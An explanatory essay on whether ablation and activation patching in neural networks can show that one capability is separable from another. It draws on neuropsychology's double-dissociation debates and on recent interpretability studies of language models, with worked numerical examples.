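# Whether removing or swapping activations shows that one capability of a neural network is separable from another

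## Removing and swapping activations, and what "separable" can mean

Ablation and activation patching are methods for finding which parts of a neural network matter for a task. In ablation, researchers delete some of the network's internal activity and see which tasks it then fails. In patching, they overwrite that activity with activity recorded on a different input. Both methods resemble lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from the deficits that follow damage to it. Researchers have also borrowed the inference that two abilities are separable if one fails after the damage and the other survives. Neuropsychologists have argued over this inference for decades. Whether it follows depends on exactly what the intervention removed and on what "separable" means, since the word covers at least four different claims.

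### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word in the text. These numbers are the activations, and each place in the list is, loosely speaking, a neuron. The list has 512 places in Pythia-70m, a small open model, but three are enough to explain how activations are removed and swapped.

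Suppose a toy model has just read "The keys" and its activation is x = (2, 1, 5). After "The key", the activation is (−1, −3, 5). The third number is the same in both and might record that the text is English. To produce a verb, the model adds 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second, then writes "are" if the sum is positive and "is" if it is negative. The sum is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 for "The keys" and −0.6 − 2.4 = −3 for "The key".

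The weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) define a direction r in activation space. The sum is the dot product r·x, which measures how far the activation x extends along r, since r is a unit vector (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). In this model, a combination of two neurons represents the noun's grammatical number, rather than any single neuron. A subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations, such as the plane that the first two neurons span.

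Some real models come close to this picture. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traces subject-verb agreement in English to an attention head, a component that carries information from one word position to another. The head encodes whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction, and a neuron responds to that direction. Positive activation of the neuron promotes "are" and "were", while negative activation promotes "is" and "was".

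Examining neurons one by one may not separate concepts, because a single neuron can carry parts of several. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a three-neuron example. A network could give each concept its own neuron, with (1, 0, 0) for "noun", (0, 1, 0) for "singular" and (0, 0, 1) for "animal". An engineer could rewrite it so that "noun" becomes (0.5, −3, 2), "singular" becomes (1.5, 7, 4) and "animal" becomes (6, −2.5, 1), without changing the network's behaviour, so long as no nonlinear step intervened. Setting the second neuron to zero would delete only "singular" in the original network but corrupt all three concepts in the rewritten one. Real networks contain nonlinear steps, which push them somewhat towards one concept per neuron, but many neurons still mix several.

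### Removing part of an activation

The common kinds of ablation differ in what they replace the activation with. Zero ablation uses zeros. Applied to the whole toy activation, it gives (0, 0, 0), which deletes both the noun's number and the 5 that marked the text as English. If the model then fails to write "are", either deletion could be the cause. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also point out that zero has no special meaning for a network, and they consider mean ablation slightly more principled.

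Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of inputs, which is (0.5, −1, 5) for the two toy prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another input, such as (−1, −3, 5) from "The key". The third value stays 5 in both cases. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation in general delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant. The choice of inputs therefore determines what the ablation removes. If the set had included French sentences, the mean would also have blurred information about which language the text is in. The replacement value can also disturb the rest of the network.

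A more selective operation removes one direction by projection:

x' = x − r(r·x)

To remove the direction r from an activation x, researchers multiply r by the activation's reading along r and subtract the result from x. For "The keys", the reading is 2, so they subtract (1.2, 1.6, 0), which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5). The new reading along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and everything perpendicular to r is unchanged. To remove a whole subspace, they repeat the subtraction for each of a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Subtracting twice as much reverses the sign of the reading, so 2 becomes −2.

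| Operation on (2, 1, 5) | Result | Reading along r | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 5) | 2 | are |
| Zero the whole activation | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | no preference |
| Zero the first neuron | (0, 1, 5) | 0.8 | are |
| Put in the mean of the two prompts | (0.5, −1, 5) | −0.5 | is |
| Put in the activation for "The key" | (−1, −3, 5) | −3 | is |
| Remove r by projection | (0.8, −0.6, 5) | 0 | no preference |
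| Flip along r | (−0.4, −2.2, 5) | −2 | is |

In a real model, several directions may carry the same information. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe iterative nullspace projection, a procedure for this case. Researchers train a simple classifier to tell singular from plural from the activations, project out the direction it relies on, then repeat the process with a new classifier on what remains. If the network then gets worse at choosing the verb, the network was using the information they removed.

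In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) found a single axis in the later layers that governs subject-verb agreement. The score was the probability that a model leans more towards a plural verb after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was at least 0.91 with only this axis kept, at most 0.25 with it removed, and at most 0.10 with it flipped. In one prompt, "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. A model that had merely lost the number of the subject should score 0.5, so the lower scores after removal mean that the remaining activations favoured the wrong verb form.

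Deleting a feature can also have the effect of inserting its opposite, if the network represents the opposite by the feature's absence. Solinsky and Pakhomov worked with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a short list of items that people can try to label. When they removed the "plural" features from a plural noun, Pythia-70m produced singular verbs. Removing the corresponding "singular" features had less effect. They infer that the model marks the plural and leaves the singular unmarked. Two larger models gave similar results.

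Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) say in *Causal Abstraction* that any kind of ablation can help determine whether a network uses a concept, but does not describe how the network uses it.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

Patching starts from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a clean prompt, "The keys", which the model continues with "are", and a corrupted prompt, "The key", which it continues with "is". Researchers run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, overwriting the activation at one chosen place with the saved one, and compare the scores of "are" and "is" with and without the patch. If the patch moves the model from "is" to "are", the activation at that place carried the subject's number and later layers used it. Repeating this at each place shows where the information travels. *Shared Circuits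 for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches every attention head in turn, using prompts that differ only in the subject pronoun and the verb form it calls for.

One can also patch a single direction r. If s is the saved activation and x the current one, then x' = x + r(r·s − r·x) replaces the component of x along r with that of s and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

A patch tests only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that register the language, and may not affect recall of the fact. Copying activations from the clean run (on the original prompt) into the corrupted run (on the changed prompt) shows which activations suffice to restore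 the behaviour. Copying in the other direction shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this second kind of copying as equivalent to resample ablation, so removing and swapping overlap.

### Abilities, tendencies and dissociations

All of these experiments measure a change in a test score, which is not the same as a capability. Harding and Sharadin discuss what a capability is in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), they hold that a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A tendency, or propensity, is a system's disposition to behave in a certain way, regardless of what it could do.

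In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express the difference between a capability and a tendency mathematically. Let θ be a system's level of some trait. If the trait is a capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on θ, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More capability never lowers this probability. If the trait is a tendency, the probability is a product of two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only when θ is neither too low nor too high. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even though both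 may be able to calculate these averages.

An ablation can shift a tendency in the same way. A model that refuses every arithmetic question after an ablation scores zero, whether or not it can still do arithmetic. Schiffman's flip is a milder case. A score of 0.10 or less means that the models still distinguish singular from plural but consistently choose the wrong verb. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, note that performance does not always match competence: a model may pass a test by memorising patterns, without the competence the test is supposed to measure, and errors do not always prove that the competence is absent.

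Researchers borrow their terms for patterns of loss from neuropsychology. In a single dissociation, one intervention impairs ability A and spares ability B. In a double dissociation, a second intervention also impairs B and spares A. Researchers look for the second result partly because a single dissociation could be explained by A being the harder task. The classic clinical example comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and without much grammar but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) looks for counterparts of the two conditions in language models with damaged components. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), a double dissociation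 means that ablating one subspace selectively impairs one task and ablating another selectively impairs the other.

### Four claims under one word

Take A to be subject-verb agreement and B to be arithmetic. Someone who calls A separable from B may be making any of these claims:

1. Selective impairment: some intervention impairs agreement and spares arithmetic.
2. Different parts: the network uses some neurons, directions or components for agreement and others for arithmetic.
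3. Functional independence: the part that serves agreement could do its work even if the part that serves arithmetic did nothing, provided its inputs came from somewhere else.
4. Independent learning: a network could have learned arithmetic without ever learning agreement.

An experiment can show selective impairment fairly directly. The other three claims go beyond the experiment. The claim that two capabilities use different parts is about the undamaged network, and it depends on how researchers define the parts. They often use circuits, which are small parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on one task when everything else is ablated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits for different groups of inputs to a single task had different components but showed no difference in what they did. The same tests did detect a difference in function on a second task,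 which was built to have two routes. Different components therefore do not necessarily mean different mechanisms. Functional independence concerns a situation that may never arise in the network as it stands. Independent learning concerns other networks altogether, so the claim means little until someone specifies which networks and what they train on.

An invented case shows that selective impairment can hold while the other three claims fail. In this case, the toy model also handles longer sentences, where it adds 1 to its reading of the subject if the noun next to the verb is plural and subtracts 1 if that noun is singular. A is agreement in long sentences whose two nouns differ in number, and B is agreement in short sentences. The undamaged model has both abilities. In "The keys to the cabinet" the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so it writes "are", and in "The key to the cabinets" the sum is −3 +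 1 = −2, so it writes "is". Setting the first neuron to zero shrinks the reading to 0.8 after a plural subject and to −2.4 after a singular one. The model still gets short sentences right, but in "The keys to the cabinet" the sum is now 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so it writes "is". It now writes "is" in every sentence that tests A, so if half of those sentences have plural subjects, it does no better than guessing.

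The ablation has impaired A and spared B, yet both abilities use the same direction, spread over the same two neurons. Functional independence fails as well, because the same part serves both abilities, and both would be lost if it did nothing. Independent learning also fails if training rewards confidence as well as correctness, and so widens the readings until they reach 2 and −3 whichever sentences the model trains on. A model trained only on short sentences then ends up with readings large enough for the long ones, so it cannot learn B without A. Training would never have left the model in the state the ablation produced. Weakening r further would not produce the reverse pattern, with long sentences intact and short ones failing, so this is a single dissociation.

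The opposite mismatch also occurs. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's rewritten network, "noun" and "animal" each have their own direction, but zeroing any single neuron damages both.

The differences matter to people who want to remove one ability from a model, such as knowledge of how to build a weapon, and keep the rest. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. They found that ablating the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered for one task often harmed other tasks about as much, while circuits made up of individual neurons were more specific. Someone who ablated those larger components to remove one ability could also lose much of the rest.

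Researchers hold three views on whether damage to a system can show that two of its abilities are separate. The first is that selective damage, especially a double dissociation, is good evidence of separateness. The second is that damage patterns do not reveal separate parts, because a system without such parts can produce the same patterns. The third is that the answer depends on the kind of unit researchers ablate and the measure they use, so the same network may count as divided at the level of subspaces but not at the level of neurons.

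## The view that selective damage is good evidence of separate abilities

The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), discusses early findings in rats that show why a single dissociation proves little. In 1930 the psychologist Karl Lashley reported that rats ran a complex maze badly after losing more than 15% of the cortex, whichever part they lost, but ran a simpler maze without trouble even after losing 50%. A rat that has lost 30% therefore does badly on the complex maze but not the simple one, which is a single dissociation. The complex maze may just need more cortex, so this result does not show that rats have one brain region for complex mazes and another for simple ones.

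The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber faced the same problem in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the ability to tell them apart by touch survives, the temporal lobes may serve vision but not touch, or they may serve both, with vision more vulnerable to damage. Teuber proposed looking for a second lesion elsewhere that impairs touch but spares vision. He named the combined pattern a double dissociation and called it "what is needed for conclusive proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, though he still thought the argument valuable.

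The value of this kind of evidence became clear in research on memory. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, fitted this theory. He could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory, as one would expect if long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and something more. The theory ruled out the reverse pattern, but Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then found it in KF, a man with a head injury who could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material at a normal rate. Shallice later recalled telling Warrington, when she first described the case to him, that it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists moved towards theories in which information can enter long-term memory without passing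 through the short-term store for digits and words.

HM and KF are a double dissociation in a slightly different sense from Teuber's, which required knowing where the lesions were. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the components of the mind more than their location in the brain, dropped that requirement. According to Max Coltheart, one of the founders of the field, they must instead assume that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, that damage can remove components but not create new ones (which he called subtractivity), and that all healthy people have the same components. They need the last assumption because HM and KF were different people and psychologists tested neither before his injury.

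Neural network researchers have an advantage in some of these respects. They can apply two ablations to identical copies of one network, so a difference between the results cannot come from a difference between individuals. They can also test the network before and after each ablation and choose exactly which neurons to remove. The assumption of subtractivity is less secure, because later layers can offset part of an ablation's effect.

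### The resource artefact

Shallice called the pattern in Lashley's rats a resource artefact. His own example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. That difference is no reason to think the brain reads the two kinds of word with different systems.

Suppose abilities A and B draw on one shared resource, of which an undamaged system has 1 unit. A needs 0.8 of it and B needs 0.3. Damage that leaves 0.5 abolishes A and spares B. Damage that leaves 0.2 abolishes both, and damage that leaves 0.9 spares both. No amount of damage abolishes B while sparing A. If researchers also find damage that does this, the shared resource alone cannot explain their results.

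The argument does not need sharp thresholds. Let f_A(r) and f_B(r) be the scores on A and B when an amount r of the resource is left, and assume only that neither score ever falls as r grows. One ablation leaves r₁ and another leaves r₂. If A does better after the first ablation, then

f_A(r₁) > f_A(r₂), which requires r₁ > r₂.

If B does better after the second, then

f_B(r₂) > f_B(r₁), which requires r₂ > r₁.

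Both cannot be true, so no single resource of this kind can explain the result, however the two scores depend on it.

This proof compares the two ablations on the same task. Comparing the two tasks after the same ablation is not enough, as Shallice showed in 1988. In the following invented case, B's score falls in proportion to the loss of the resource, while A's stays high at first and then drops sharply.

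| | Resource left | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ablation | 0.6 | 95% | 60% |
| Second ablation | 0.3 | 10% | 30% |

The network does better on A than on B after the first ablation, and better on B than on A after the second. One resource explains all four scores, although they look like a double dissociation, and the second ablation was worse for both abilities. Shallice (1991), in *Precis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, argued that researchers can minimize such artefacts by relying on clear cases, such as "classical" dissociations, in which the spared ability stays within the normal range. Davies adds that even two classical dissociations may fail the test if the patients do not differ significantly from each other on each task.

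The proof also assumes that more of the resource never hurts either ability. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can produce a double dissociation if it helps A and harms B. For example, strengthening a language model's inclination to answer "yes" raises its score on questions whose right answer is "yes" and lowers its score on the rest, and weakening the inclination does the opposite. Doing both would produce a double dissociation between two sets of questions that need the same knowledge. Dunn and Kirsner recommend looking for a reversed association, in which the two scores rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. A single process cannot produce that pattern if each score depends on it monotonically, whether upwards or downwards.

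Two resources can also produce a double dissociation when both abilities use both of them. If A needs 0.8 of the first resource and 0.3 of the second, and B needs the reverse, then halving the first abolishes only A and halving the second abolishes only B. Davies describes such a case, in which two modules serve both tasks to different degrees. A double dissociation in which each ability does better under a different ablation therefore supports the claim that there are at least two resources to damage, but it does not show that either resource serves only one ability.

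### An inference to the best explanation

Davies treats double dissociation as ordinary evidence, which supports separate components to the extent that they explain the pattern better than the alternatives do. He concludes that it was never a rule of deduction, and that critics who show it is logically invalid are attacking a position few neuropsychologists held. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he distinguishes the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable given all the evidence, from the "loveliest", which would give the most understanding if true.

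His main example is reading aloud. People with surface dyslexia can read regular words and made-up words such as "slint" but mispronounce irregular ones, so that "pint" rhymes with "mint". People with phonological dyslexia can read both regular and irregular real words but struggle with made-up ones. Coltheart and colleagues propose that people read aloud by two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that converts letters to sounds, and that each disorder results from damage to one route. The explanation is simple, and their computer model based on it reproduces both disorders. But other explanations are possible, since some networks show double dissociations without separate modules for the two tasks.

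Davies illustrates the strength of the evidence with an imaginary brain that has only two locations. According to one theory, a single system performs both tasks, and a double dissociation (DD) between two patients then has a probability of 0.001. According to the other theory, there are two systems. They are equally likely to be spread over the whole brain, which again gives 0.001, or to occupy one location each. If each has its own location, the probability is 0.1 when the patients' lesions are in different places and 0 when they are in the same place. With both possibilities for the lesions equally likely,

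P(DD | two systems) = ½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255.

The double dissociation is 25.5 times as probable under the theory of two systems as under its rival, so it multiplies the odds of two systems by that factor. If the lesions are known to be in different places, its probability under the two-system theory rises to 0.0505 and the factor to 50.5. This is a reason to restore, where possible, Teuber's requirement that the lesions be in different places. Researchers can always check this in a neural network because they know what they ablated.

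Even with a factor of 25.5, someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 against two systems would still think them unlikely, at about 4 to 1 against. The factor also depends on how often a single system produces double dissociations. If that probability were 0.01 and the other figures stayed the same, the factor would fall to 2.55. Supporters of the view therefore need a pattern that separate parts would readily produce, and reasons to think that a system without separate parts would rarely produce it.

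### Four kinds of reasoning in six language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern across 46 tasks. They chose four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested reasoning about the physical world and nine tested reasoning about other people. They studied six models from four families, with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters.

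Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed in a detail that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In one social task, Ali has just won a competition in the original prompt and lost it in the alternative, and the model has to judge how Ali feels. Han and colleagues kept only the pairs for which a model answered both prompts correctly.

They then estimated how much each neuron in the feed-forward blocks contributed to each task, using a method called attribution patching:

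score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 2 on the original prompt and −1 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.5, its score is the difference of 3 times 0.5, or 1.5. The score approximates the effect of patching that neuron, and the method computes it for every neuron at once. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

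To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons on both tasks' lists by the number on either list. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, that would correspond to about 300 and 76 shared neurons out of the 1,311 on each task's list. When they used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains. But two tasks in the same domain still did not share most of their top neurons, so overlap alone does not establish that a domain has a common mechanism.

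Han and colleagues used ablations to test whether the neurons mattered. They took the neurons selected for one task and, while the model worked on a second task, replaced their activations with those from an alternative prompt for the second task. For example, a model given "86 + 15 =" would receive the activations for "86 + 16 =" in the neurons selected for subject-verb agreement. If addition relied on those neurons, the model would tend towards 102 instead of 101. Across all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not.

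| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on own domain's tasks | Drop on other domains' tasks | Drop on this domain from others' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.46% | 0.38% |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.01% | 1.91% |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.14% | 4.22% |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 1.99% | 3.72% |

The proof about resources requires comparing the third and last columns of figures. Language tasks lost 20.4% when Han and colleagues replaced neurons selected for other language tasks, but 0.38% when they replaced neurons from other domains. Physical tasks lost 16.0% and 4.22% in the same two conditions. On these averages, each domain does worst under its own ablation. If all four domains depend on one resource, differences in difficulty cannot explain this pattern. Average accuracy before the ablations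 was also similar in all four, between 81% and 85%.

Social reasoning is the weakest case. Neuron overlap was significantly higher within social reasoning than between it and the other domains, but the difference between the ablations was not significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146). The remaining evidence that the models handle social reasoning separately is mainly that it involves different neurons, which by itself is little evidence of what those neurons do.

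Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the model's language neurons to zero, it made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they set its physical-reasoning neurons to zero instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This is a double dissociation, though it comes from a single question and from ablating 5% of the neurons.

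### What the paired prompts leave out

Patching tests only what differs between two prompts, so a neuron that is equally active on both, like the third one in the toy model, scores zero no matter how much the model depends on it. The ablation would miss it too.

This could hide much of what the abilities share. Suppose all 46 tasks relied on a group of neurons that represent the instructions in a prompt. Both prompts in a pair usually contain the same instructions, so these neurons could have the same activations on both. They would then appear on none of the lists, and the overlap between domains would still be 3.0%. Many of the physical tasks also include two worked examples before the question, which are the same in both prompts. Neurons that extract the pattern from those examples could be essential and still score zero. The results therefore concern neurons that distinguish one answer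 from another, which may be a small part of what each ability needs. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last position in the prompt and left out attention heads.

One of their controls answers part of this objection. In Qwen2.5-32B, they repeated the ablations with zeros and with average activations, neither of which depends on the alternative prompt. The damage was still selective. Other domains' tasks lost only 0.6% or 0.7%, while the drops on a domain's own tasks were as follows:

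| Domain | Activations from alternative prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Formal | 32.9% | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| Physical | 14.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Social | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Han and colleagues explain that the drops are much smaller because zeros and averages only withhold information, while an activation from the alternative prompt misleads the model. The headline figure of 25.9% is therefore a poor guide to how much a model loses without these neurons, since it would keep most of its physical and social reasoning. The control also doesn't address the central problem, because Han and colleagues ablated the same neurons as before, which never included those equally active on both prompts.

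As another control, Han and colleagues varied how many neurons they selected. With the top 0.05%, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them, but with the top 5% it was only 1.4 times (14.1% against 10.2%). The ablations followed the same trend. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% reduced performance on a domain's own tasks by 43.0% and on other domains' tasks by 16.6%. Han and colleagues infer that the most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking and that lower-ranked neurons serve several domains. They add that large lists inevitably overlap more. But chance explains little of the overlap, since two random lists of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%, and two random lists of 0.1% by about 0.05%. The 3.0% overlap between domains is about sixty times that 0.05%, although part of the excess may be due to important neurons clustering in the same layers.

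The comparison with GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, tests whether tasks in one domain activate the same neurons just because they share a vocabulary, without any reasoning. GPT-2 answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. GPT-2 usually chose the same answer to both prompts. If vocabulary explained the four groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 too, but the difference between overlap within and across domains was much weaker than in the large models and came mostly from the language tasks. Without those, it was only marginally significant (p = 0.05). The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 is also roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and may represent topics less distinctly as well as reason worse.

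Han and colleagues tested the role of the prompts' wording more directly. They grouped the tasks using four measures of text similarity, and none recovered the domains as well as neuron overlap did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the best text measure 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their wording predicted, though this effect was smallest for the measure trained to match human judgements of meaning (0.14, against 0.38 to 0.47 for the others). Vocabulary alone therefore does not explain the result. These tests do not measure how much the domains share outside the selected neurons.

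### Arithmetic and grammar, recall and reasoning

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, approached the question from the other side, by keeping a circuit and corrupting everything else. They studied ten tasks in five models with between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, borrowing some of the language tasks from Hanna and colleagues, who had found some separation between linguistic form and other uses of language. A circuit here is the 2.5% of connections between components that score highest for a task. Kisako and colleagues left one task's circuit intact while the model did another task, replaced the activity on all other connections with activity from a corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the lost performance the circuit restored. A value of 1 means all of it and 0 means none. In Qwen3-8B, three of the tasks gave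 these results:

| Circuit kept | Arithmetic | Subject-verb agreement | Naming a category ("roses, and other …") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuit is useless for agreement, as the view would predict. It does not depend on numerals, since it restored 0.53 of performance on the same sums written in words, nearly as much as the circuit found for the word version (0.57). The boundary between arithmetic and language is less clear. The agreement circuit restored about as much performance on arithmetic as on category naming, which is a language task, and the category naming circuit did little for agreement. The circuits may be specific to tasks more than to the two broad abilities. Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap between circuits need not mean strong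 independence, because a few shared connections may account for much of the performance.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report a classic double dissociation in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 questions that required recalling a fact and 30 that required reasoning, including puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Disabling the components they had identified with recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling those for reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling an equal number of random components lowered both by 2%, so the spared ability declined about as much as it would from any damage of that size.

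These are the right comparisons, but with only 30 questions, 15% is four or five answers. Some of the paired questions also differ in more than the need to reason. "What is the capital of France?" requires a stored fact, whereas the matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The second ability might be copying an answer from the prompt rather than reasoning, in which case the dissociation would be real but mislabeled.

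### From joint damage to shared machinery

If selective damage is evidence of separate parts, damage to two abilities at once might seem to be evidence of shared parts. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) reason this way in *On Emergent Social World Models* about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, and pragmatics, the ability to understand what speakers mean beyond their literal words. They first found a correlation of 0.68 between the two abilities across 48 models, then performed ablations on 20 of those models.

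Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for units involved in theory of mind by comparing activations on two kinds of story. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model must say where Tom will look first. In the other, a printed bus schedule is out of date, and the model must say what time it shows. Both involve outdated information, but only the first involves a belief. The researchers built eight such selection procedures from several types of story. Each selected at most 1% of a model's units, which they set to zero. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units that responded least to the difference between the stories.

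Averaged over models and procedures, the ablation lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control ablation did, while general language ability did not reliably fall. Shared machinery would produce this pattern, but Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and several of their results explain the caution. On the scale of their statistical model, theory of mind dropped by 0.25, only 0.06 more than under the control ablation, which zeroed unresponsive units. The effect on pragmatics was not reliably larger than the effect on general language. Only three of the eight procedures clearly produced the expected difference from the control. Selected models also became worse at entity tracking, which means following where things are and what state they are in. A reader needs entity tracking to follow the story of Tom's keys and many ordinary conversations,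 so theory of mind and pragmatics may share entity tracking and nothing specifically social.

Neuropsychologists usually consider joint damage weaker evidence than selective damage, because two separate components may lie so close together in the brain that almost any injury to one also harms the other. Coltheart called such associations "uninteresting to cognitive psychology". An ablation can likewise remove two separate mechanisms together if the selection procedure picks units from both, even though units in a network have no physical neighbours. It can also disturb the rest of the network enough to harm many abilities, which is why the control ablation matters.

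Later experiments can also overturn evidence for a shared mechanism more easily than a double dissociation. If a more precise ablation separates two abilities that earlier ablations damaged together, the earlier results no longer support a single shared mechanism. But a coarser ablation that damages both abilities does not undo an earlier double dissociation, because removing enough of any network impairs everything it can do.

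## The view that damage patterns do not reveal separate parts

How much a double dissociation proves depends on how often a system without separate parts would produce one. Davies illustrated his argument with an invented probability of 0.001, and sceptics have tried to show that the real figure can be much higher. Some damaged small artificial networks whose workings they knew, and others described systems in which two abilities use all the same parts and still fail separately.

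### A network that learned forty words

People with deep dyslexia sometimes replace a written word with one of related meaning, such as "ocean" for "river". Nearly all of them read concrete words better than abstract ones. A patient called PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, and another, DE, read 70% and 10%. The one known exception was CAV, who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones, and who could read "applause" and "evidence" but not "milk" or "tree". PW did better than CAV on concrete words but worse on abstract ones, so differences in difficulty alone cannot explain the pattern. The pattern could be taken as evidence that the brain handles the two kinds of word in different places.

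In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) built a network that has no such division and can still fail in both ways. They trained it on 20 pairs of words, each with a concrete word and an abstract word that differ by one letter, such as "flea" and "plea". The network's 32 input units for the letters feed ten intermediate units, which feed 98 units that each stand for a feature of meaning, such as "living" or "has duration". The second half of the network converts the meaning into a pronunciation.

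The meaning units also form a loop with ten "clean-up" units. Activity goes round this loop several times for each word, and each pass moves a blurred meaning closer to one the network has learned. The meaning the network arrives at therefore depends on both the direct pathway from the letters and the clean-up loop.

Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7, based on evidence that people find it easier to state facts about the things concrete words refer to. They then removed between 5% and 70% of one set of connections at random, repeating this 50 times for each set and amount, and counted the words the network still pronounced correctly.

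| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 10% from intermediate to meaning units | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| 20% from meaning to clean-up units | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| 70% from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| 70% from clean-up to meaning units | 12.2% | 21.6% |

Damage to the direct pathway produced a pattern like PW's, though less extreme, and severe damage to the clean-up loop produced one like CAV's. The results in the first and fourth rows form the stricter kind of double dissociation, because each type of word did better under a different lesion.

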